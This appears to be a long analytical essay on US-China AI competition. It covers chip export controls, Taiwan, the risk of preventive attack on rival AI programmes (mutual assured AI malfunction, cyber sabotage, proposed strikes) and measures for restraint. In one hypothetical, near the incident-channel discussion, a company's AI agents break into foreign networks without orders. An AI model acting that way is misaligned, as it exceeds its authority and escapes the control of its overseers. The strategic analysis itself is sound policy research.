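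The best evidence of Beijing's view may be its handling of Nvidia's H200 chip. In May 2026 American authorities approved sales to ten large Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. A government that thought it had only months to avoid permanent defeat would probably have taken the chips. Beijing seems to have judged that dependence on American suppliers was the greater danger, which suggests it expects a long contest.

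That evidence dates from when Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, and Beijing may judge differently now. The first reactions were mild. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Party-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who said tighter controls would partly limit computing power but could speed up the switch to Chinese chips. The analysts were not officials, but a Party newspaper would be unlikely to print a view the leadership strongly opposed.

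### The comparison with Japan's oil embargo

Critics of the controls sometimes compare them to the embargo that preceded Japan's 1941 attack. Both denied a rival something it could not quickly replace, but the situations differ in most other ways.

| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The fleet could not sail without imported oil | The most advanced AI needs foreign chips, but most of the economy and armed forces do not |
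| Stocks | Enough for about 21 months of war | Installed chips keep working for years |
| Substitutes | Very few | Chinese chips, with 41% of the home market in 2025, but slower |
| Time limit | Oil and naval forecasts both favoured attacking by early 1942 | No fixed date |
| Military option | Capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies | Attack Taiwan, probably destroying the factories |

The comparison with Japan fails most clearly on the effect of waiting. Japan used up its oil while it waited, but China keeps the chips it has, and its factories gain time to improve. Rhodium Group expects the gap to be smaller in 2030 than in 2027 under either American policy if Chinese production grows strongly. If Beijing also expects its position to improve, it has a reason to wait.

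China can also retaliate without war because it dominates the supply of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States. In July 2025, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

The comparison fits sudden changes in the controls better, because these can resemble the July 1941 freeze of Japanese assets. In late 2026 the United States began to cut off access to rented chips just as Huawei was running out of foreign memory. China could therefore lose two sources of computing power within months, and abrupt shifts of this kind are the most dangerous in Fearon's model.

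A belief about AI could also give Beijing a deadline, even though chips do not. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many American supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in computing power before AI can build its own successors. If Chinese leaders came to share that belief, they might decide that better chips in 2030 would arrive too late.

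### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would fight to defend the island. The dispute is decades older than the AI rivalry, so a war could start there for reasons unrelated to chips.

China could not expect to capture a working supply of chips. TSMC's factories rely on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and on the spare parts and engineers that keep them running. Fighting, sabotage or an export ban would probably stop production within weeks. An attack would make more sense as a way to deny chips to the United States.

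Even then, an attack on Taiwan would work slowly, because it would cut off most new chips but leave existing American data centres running. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 26 years to produce as much computing power as Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone, and almost five years even if it doubled its output every year. A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough within months would gain little by attacking, because American companies could make the breakthrough with chips they already had. An attack would matter more if the breakthrough were several years away, but China would then also have more time to catch up peacefully.

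Denying China chips both increases and reduces its incentive to attack Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies depend on TSMC, directly or through smuggled and rented chips, a war would destroy their supply. Strict controls weaken this deterrent because China has less to lose if it is already cut off. But the controls also slow China's military use of AI, which could make an invasion less likely to succeed.

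On balance, complete denial probably raises the incentive slightly. The effect is likely to be small compared with the other consequences of a war over Taiwan, which could include heavy military losses, the collapse of China's trade with the West and a nuclear exchange. The effect would grow if Chinese leaders believed that American AI was about to threaten their survival.

### The cases for and against the controls

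Supporters of the controls can point to how much China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By Epoch AI's measure, that is more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Supporters such as Amodei also want controls because they could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for safety.

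Opponents reply that the controls gain time now but create a stronger competitor later. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for keeping China dependent on American technology, though he would also profit from the sales. However, China set out to lead the world in chips in 2014, eight years before the main controls. Selling it more chips would probably not end that effort, and Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that it does not want to be dependent.

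The controls could also create the danger they are meant to prevent, because a larger American lead gives China more reason to fear being left behind permanently. So far China has responded by subsidising its chip industry, restricting rare earths and finding ways around the rules, much as the United States and the Soviet Union built weapons when they feared decline. That record is evidence against the claim that the controls are pushing China towards war. But it covers four years in which the controls leaked heavily, so it is weaker evidence about how China would respond to controls that worked.

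## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli bombing that had begun three days earlier, not trying to slow anyone's AI research. The attack shows that a state already at war may strike data centres, but it is weak evidence about whether a state at peace would do so to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

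### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack on the other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Congress about China's AI plans in 2021, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

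*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state building a superintelligent AI would endanger every other state if it lost control of it. If the state kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage large enough to upset the nuclear balance and leave other countries at its mercy. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not it went as planned. In the usual theory of preventive war, a declining state fears only its rival's success, so the fear of an accident adds a second motive.

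Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which AI gives a state much better drones or cyber weapons but leaves its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. Their case for sabotage is much weaker if AI brings only subnuclear dominance, because a rival could still protect its survival without attacking.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a rival could escalate against a state's AI project. The rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage it, attack it openly by computer, bomb it, and finally widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that bombing is probably unnecessary because spying and sabotage are relatively easy. It also argues that a state probably couldn't escape the threat by building underground, since construction could take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could interfere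 before it was finished.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. According to the paper, MAIM needs no treaty, only that both sides recognise that each can disable the other's most dangerous projects. The paper predicts that the resulting standoff will delay superintelligence and give states a reason to negotiate.

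This reasoning counts against the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would notice such a project and would not wait for the United States to finish it. If a government races because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first, it should expect a rival with the same beliefs to try to stop it, perhaps by attacking its programme.

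A government could avoid this conclusion if its rival did not share its beliefs about AI, did not know about the project or could not stop it. Each of these is possible, but relying on the rival's ignorance would be a large risk.

### Problems with the threat

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. In the Cold War each superpower threatened to retaliate after an attack, so it could wait until the other side had struck. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act first against a rival that has not attacked anyone. If the threat fails, the state must back down or carry out a preventive attack on a country that may have nuclear weapons.

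*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI programme is not credible. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else, a new AI model might be a modest improvement or the start of an intelligence explosion, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

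The objection that there are hundreds of sites applies most strongly to bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on cyber sabotage, which would not need to destroy every site. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent. They write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, yet they also value cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion. A state that does not detect the sabotage may blame its own engineers and carry on. If it does detect it, it may retaliate.

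Secrecy also makes the theory hard to test. Training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so a successful saboteur could pass off the damage as ordinary failure. If a rival's project falls behind, outsiders may not know whether MAIM is working, and they cannot conclude that no sabotage has happened just because none has come to light.

Sabotage might also only delay a rival. A state that is seven months behind, China's average lag since 2023, would have to delay the leader by seven months just to draw level. If the leader normally advances faster than the trailing state, the trailing state would then have to sabotage it again to keep up.

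Delaying a rival would be more useful if AI were already speeding up its own development, because the rival would lose more progress with each month of delay. A saboteur therefore has a reason to wait until the rival is close to a breakthrough, but by then the saboteur may have little time to check whether the breakthrough is real.

A point that Karl Mueller cites in the collection by Kreps and colleagues does favour MAIM: a state losing the AI race might happily accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for equal damage to the leader's, because it has less to lose. To deter this, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI, and such a threat may be hard to believe in response to a minor cyberattack.

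MAIM seems more convincing as an explanation of why states would be tempted to sabotage each other than as a stable form of deterrence. States can most credibly threaten the mildest forms of sabotage, which are also the least likely to stop a determined state.

### The CNAS proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly discuss how China might respond to an American project. In an August 2026 report published by the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States might do if China were ahead. He thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough is possible despite the American lead, and points to China's progress in robotics.

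CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes wants the government to examine diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes, among other options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his suggestion that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Stokes thinks cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

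The military option includes strikes on data centres before China has AGI, which would be preventive attacks by any definition. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French report on the proposal.

News coverage focused on military strikes, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). But the formal recommendation is only to hold an exercise to study intervention.

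Studying an attack in advance could make it less likely. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of options for attacking China's nuclear programme showed how little an attack would achieve, and the United States did not attack. Stokes said at an event in September that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. They might discover that they could never get it. A government that had not done this work would have to improvise in a crisis, when officials would have less time to notice a bad assumption.

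But planning for an attack is also dangerous, particularly when a rival can read about it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how data centres might be used in future "the height of recklessness". Guancha, a Chinese news site, called the proposal reckless in the extreme in a headline on 4 September, and said it used an imagined technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Chinese officials who took the proposal seriously might hide more of their AI work. The United States would then have worse intelligence about it, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden investment leads states to attack on suspicion.

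The case for strikes is also weaker if, as CNAS argues, AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The United States would then have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, and copying it might be safer than bombing the programme. But Stokes warns that for decades American intelligence has had no organisation for gathering technological secrets.

CNAS also warns that the four phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A president might then never know that China was about to reach AGI, or might wrongly believe it several times. In either case, a plan that depends on acting at the right moment would be of little use.

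### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), draws on theories of preventive war to set out the variables that make it more likely, and applies them to three scenarios involving AGI. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

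These are judgements about politics rather than measurements, since no state has ever had a monopoly on AGI. The second conclusion is also surprising, because the trailing state seems to have more reason to be desperate.

One possible explanation comes from the bargaining model. Suppose a state with an AGI monopoly has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only 50% once its rival also has AGI. A trailing state has a 50% chance now, but only 20% if its rival gets AGI first. Each expects its chance of winning to fall by 30 percentage points. If d is 0.9, as in the earlier example, the monopolist attacks if the cost of war, c, is below 7, but the trailing state attacks only if c is below 4. The monopolist will accept a more destructive war because it is more likely to win.

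The monopolist might have other advantages. It could use AGI to plan and carry out the attack, and it would know from experience what the technology can do. A trailing state would have to guess whether its rival's AI was dangerous enough to justify a war.

However, a state that loses its monopoly faces an equal, while a trailing state whose rival gains one may fear for its survival. In the bargaining model, that fear can make an attack rational even if it would do the attacker great harm. RAND's ranking could therefore reverse if the trailing state's leaders expected conquest or subjugation.

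The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which the United States let end without a war. But the few bombs it had then gave it only a limited military advantage, so a state with a monopoly on AGI may be more tempted to go to war to keep it.

Loss framing leads to the same prediction as RAND's analysis. People adjust quickly to gains, so leaders with an AGI monopoly might soon regard it as normal. They would then see a rival's success as a loss, even if their own AI was as good as before. Leaders of a state that had never had AGI might see failing to get it first as a missed gain, which, according to prospect theory, should provoke less risk-taking. But if their reference point was their present security, they too would see a rival's monopoly as a loss.

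In the bargaining model, it does not matter whether a state has held its monopoly for a week or for three years, provided the odds and costs are the same. Loss framing, by contrast, predicts that leaders would become more willing to fight for the monopoly as they grew used to it. It also predicts that a government that had publicly prepared for parity would be less willing to attack than one that had promised permanent dominance. American leaders have promised dominance, so the second prediction could apply if the United States reaches AGI first.

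### Nuclear weapons and leaders' beliefs

James Fearon's case against preventive war rests on his view that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the stakes.

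North Korea shows how far nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, and its economy is tiny beside America's or China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. America's huge advantage in nuclear and other forces has not forced North Korea to disarm. If Fearon is right, neither China nor the United States would have to destroy the other's AGI to survive.

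Fearon accepts that AGI might somewhat improve the odds that a nuclear first strike would succeed. But he doubts many leaders would launch one on that basis, and he expects a nuclear power that felt vulnerable to improve its forces instead. He sees a greater danger in an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. An attack in that situation would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, although an AI race could make it more likely.

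Mueller replies that stability depends on what leaders believe, which is correct but incomplete. He writes that the AI race would cause a conflict only if leaders first wanted to attack and deterrence then failed. Exaggerated beliefs about AI could easily give them a motive. But Mueller thinks leaders usually avoid gambles they know are very risky. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should fail more often over AI than over other disputes, unless leaders think AI makes the world much more dangerous.

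A simple calculation shows how much these beliefs matter. Suppose a leader wants to avoid two catastrophes, subjugation by a rival with superintelligence and nuclear war, and considers them equally bad. Let s be the chance that the rival will subjugate the leader's country if nobody stops it, w the chance that an attack would prevent this, and n the chance that an attack would lead to nuclear war. If the leader waits, the chance of catastrophe is s. If the leader attacks, it is:

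n + (1 − n) × s × (1 − w)

Attacking is better if n is less than:

sw / (1 − s(1 − w))

The table gives the highest chance of nuclear war that the leader would accept.

| Believed chance of subjugation (s) | If the attack has a 30% chance of working | If it has a 60% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 23% | 38% |
| 80% | 55% | 71% |

Fearon's arguments correspond to the first row of the table, or to values even lower than those in it. A leader who accepted them would call off an attack that carried even a 4% chance of nuclear war. A leader in the last row, with the same weapons and the same rival, might attack despite a better-than-even chance of nuclear war. The figures also depend on how bad the leader thinks each catastrophe would be. If nuclear war seems twice as bad as subjugation, the highest figure falls from 71% to 29%.

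The usual loss-framing effect disappears in this example. Waiting and attacking both risk the same loss, so prospect theory and expected utility theory both favour the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe. But framing could still influence what the leader counts as a catastrophe. Suppose intelligence analysts put the chance of subjugation at 5% and the chance that the rival will merely take the lead at 45%. A leader who cannot bear to be second might treat both as disasters and act as if s were 50%. If the attack had a 30% chance of working, the acceptable risk of nuclear war would rise from 2% to 23% without any new information.

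A loss frame might also lead a state to gamble by racing ahead with dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning would lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Racing does not require attacking another country, so a leader desperate to avoid second place would probably try it first.

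### Sabotage below the nuclear threshold

Fearon's argument applies better to large attacks than to small ones. A nuclear power can credibly threaten terrible retaliation if a rival bombs its cities or invades, but it can hardly do so over a few corrupted files. Mueller thinks a nuclear response is very unlikely below some level of attack, although neither side may know in advance what that level is.

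This strengthens the case for trying sabotage before strikes, since the victim might prefer not to escalate even if it identified the attacker. The main drawback is that an attack small enough to hide may be too small to make much difference.

This does not make sabotage safe. A state under attack may be unable to tell a limited operation against its AI from preparation for war, especially if its armed forces use the same systems. Fearon notes that cyberattacks make commanders less confident that their own weapons will work. He thinks this could discourage both sides from starting a war, but warns that one side might gain a large advantage if its AI were much better at finding and disabling the other's systems. In that case, a government that found intruders in its networks during a crisis might fear that waiting would leave it unable to respond.

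A state could also attack a rival's AI sites during a war that began for other reasons. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Iran's strikes on Amazon resemble this case more than a preventive attack. Planners who looked only at the fear of being overtaken would miss this risk.

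Low estimates of the risk also depend partly on the assumption that AGI will arrive and spread slowly. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. A slow spread gives a trailing state time to adapt. The assumption looks less safe now that AI has begun to speed up its own development, although military equipment still takes time to build.

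### Whether China would see the danger

MAIM requires the trailing state to believe that its rival is about to gain a dangerous advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of threats to stop a rival from building superintelligence, expects China to follow American AI closely. It describes China as competent at spying and says American companies probably could not keep their technical progress secret. If so, China should judge the danger fairly accurately.

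But IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and remain sceptical, China might put its effort into other kinds of AI that need less computing power. It would then have little reason to sabotage American projects, because it would expect them to fail.

That scepticism lowers the risk of an attack for now, but it could make a later crisis worse. If Chinese leaders changed their minds only after an American breakthrough, their sense of danger would rise sharply within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate. They might also decide it was already too late to attack.

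If China prefers to be a fast follower, it has a further reason not to attack. Mueller points out that sabotage could then be counterproductive, while spying would help China copy American research. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

American leaders may be more likely than Chinese ones to see AGI as decisive, and so more likely to consider force if China seemed about to reach it first. The newsletter Import AI, summarising RAND's work, says the AI race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It warns that officials who know little about powerful AI will be unprepared for it, but that teaching them how great its effects could be might make them more willing to attack.

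### Crisis exercises

No government has published records of how it would decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme. The nearest substitute is a set of exercises in which people play officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and participants discussed what to recommend to the president.

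In the first stage of the exercise, participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support. In both stages, they had to judge whether the technical claims were true.

Participants disagreed about how much the first state to reach AGI would gain, and this influenced how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow, but they give officials a chance to object, as Matthew Ridgway did in 1954 to a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union.

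Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity tended to favour countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many of the practical proposals were peaceful, such as investing more, loosening energy rules and giving American laboratories access to government data.

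These results fit Mueller's claim that beliefs about AI influence how leaders respond. They are much weaker evidence of how often a real government would use force, because the participants faced no real consequences and all advised the American side. RAND's summary also gives the main themes of the discussions, not the number of people who supported each option.

Two Moonshots also cannot distinguish the effect of loss framing from the effect of different forecasts. A participant who wanted to counter China might have felt the loss of the American lead more keenly than others did, or might have expected a Chinese AGI to be more dangerous than others did. Every group faced the same scenario, so RAND could not compare people who saw the situation as a loss with people who did not.

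Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, has a longer record. Its players run governments and AI companies and decide how to compete or cooperate. In a 2024 paper, facilitators who had overseen 43 games described AI races as destabilising and cybersecurity as critical. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Because these are the facilitators' observations of a game they helped to run, they are more useful for suggesting how a crisis might develop than for showing how likely one is.

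Neither exercise was an experiment on loss framing. A direct test would give every participant the same estimates of both countries' AI, the same odds of a successful attack and the same risk of retaliation. Researchers would then tell a randomly chosen half that the United States was losing its lead, and the other half that American AI had improved since last year. If the first group was more willing to attack, the difference would have to come from the reference point.

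## Ways to reduce the pressure for preventive attack

Proposals for reducing the temptation to attack a rival's AI programme could slow the expected shift in power, make an attack less rewarding, ease the fear of what a stronger rival would do, or change what leaders count as a loss. The last approach would help only if loss framing affects the decision, whereas the others should also influence a leader who weighs the odds calmly.

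### Slowing the shift in power

In Fearon's model, slower AI progress should make a bargain easier to reach. Amodei proposed pacing AI development mainly for safety, but pacing could have this effect too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at all the major Western laboratories, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. If only the leading state slowed down, its rival would have less to fear but the leader would have more, so a mutual limit would be needed to ease the pressure on both.

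Mutual limits need inspection, which is harder for AI than for missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. But the systems most likely to shift power suddenly are general models that companies also sell to civilians, and labelling military systems would not make these models less worrying.

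The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that arms limits can work when inspection is easy. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, and battleships were hard to hide for long. The limits held for more than a decade. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, partly because many of its naval officers resented its lower ratio.

### Making an attack less rewarding

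The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for avoiding disaster however the race to AGI goes, while keeping as many options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. In Cold War planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, so that a government did not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as they improve.

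Resilience lowers an attack's chance of working. In the earlier example, a leader who saw a 50% chance of subjugation would accept up to a 38% risk of nuclear war for an attack with a 60% chance of success. If dispersal and better defences cut the chance of success to 10%, the leader would accept a risk of only about 9%. Being able to counter a rival's new weapons should also make falling behind less frightening, which would weaken America's motive to attack.

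*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes what Michael Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and could cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most, which includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, and practice at running essential services while systems are down. He expects AI to cause a growing series of separate dangers rather than a single moment when a rival can seize control.

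Deterrence by threat of sabotage, or MAIM, conflicts with both of these plans because it requires each side's AI to stay easy to damage. If AI could bring a decisive advantage, nobody could stop a well-protected programme, and a frightened rival might attack before the protection was finished. Israel faced a similar deadline at Osirak. Mazarr avoids this problem by assuming that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. That assumption may be wrong, but resilience still seems safer because it does not require leaders to judge correctly when a rival's AI has become dangerous enough to attack.

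A pledge not to attack has a precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The agreement stayed in force through their 1999 war, and neither side struck a listed site, though fear of retaliation may explain that better than the agreement does.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A trailing state may fear what the leader will do with its advantage more than the advantage itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because no one else could then punish the United States for breaking its promise.

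In a simplified version of their model, a rival can start a preventive war or wait and risk subjugation. If it considers subjugation four times as bad as the war, and the war would certainly stop the American programme, it should attack when it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 25%. That chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether the United States would use it to subjugate others.

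| Advantage is possible | United States will get it | United States would use it | Chance of subjugation | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Wait |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% | Attack |
| 80% | 80% | 35% | 22% | Wait |
| 100% | 100% | 35% | 35% | Attack |

Reassurance that lowers the third belief from 50% to 35% prevents a war only if the rival has some doubt about the technology. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint could work in realistic conditions, when rivals are unsure of both American capabilities and intentions. They doubt it would work in the hardest case, when a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it.

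In that case, most ways of making a promise believable fail. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. If breaking its word damaged its reputation by 60, it would still gain 40. Spending 60 on a gesture of goodwill beforehand would not restrain it either, because the money would be gone whatever it did next. An aggressive government would also be willing to make the gesture, since avoiding a preventive war would give it time to become dominant. Only a penalty of at least 100 for breaking the promise would change its choice, and a sum that is enormous today could become trivial after AI-driven growth. Intentions can also change after an election, or because holding power changes a government's leaders.

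Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that the United States could begin soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. These measures would make breaking a promise slower and more embarrassing, but a determined president could get around them.

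Their stronger mechanisms are speculative. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could destroy them if the United States attacked. Another is to build weapons that work only in defence. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would reassure the rival but could not be used to retaliate. A third is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cut power to military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy might fake the signal that triggers the switch. The United States might also secretly build AI or weapons without these restrictions.

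Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent for automatic punishment. The rule allowed UN sanctions to be restored without a new vote, and Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. But the United States had left the agreement in 2018 without triggering any automatic penalty. The rule therefore worked only against the weaker side, whereas a promise of restraint would have to bind the stronger one.

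The closest historical case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the bombs. Escrow raises a similar timing problem, because if the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then.

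### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The clearest commitments came from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House wrote that the countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI) and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November".

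Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Its passages on AI do not limit what either country may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The record of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, relies more on officials' statements. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xinhua's Russian-language account reports a call to prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control, but attributes it to Xi alone. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at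 Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic guardrails for AI safety. Trump gave no details of them, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

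Their wider disagreements remained. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes how far apart the leaders were that week. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips. The new American rule on rented chips took effect on the day they met.

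An incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese networks without orders, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that the government had not ordered the attack. But the channel would do little about a preventive motive, since a trailing state could understand its rival perfectly and still fear falling further behind. Human control would not remove that motive either, because people ordered every past preventive attack.

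Crisis lines have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Defining success as security

If loss framing makes leaders take more risks, a government could reduce the danger by judging its success by something other than primacy. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a foreign policy in which a rival's gains matter only if they are large enough to undermine American security. They still want the United States to try to lead in AI, but they do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes resilience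 and risk management central to competing in AI.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, because AI keeps developing in many directions and competitors can copy each advance. It puts the American lead at two to three months, shorter than most estimates. Panellists quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against treating the competition as a simple race.

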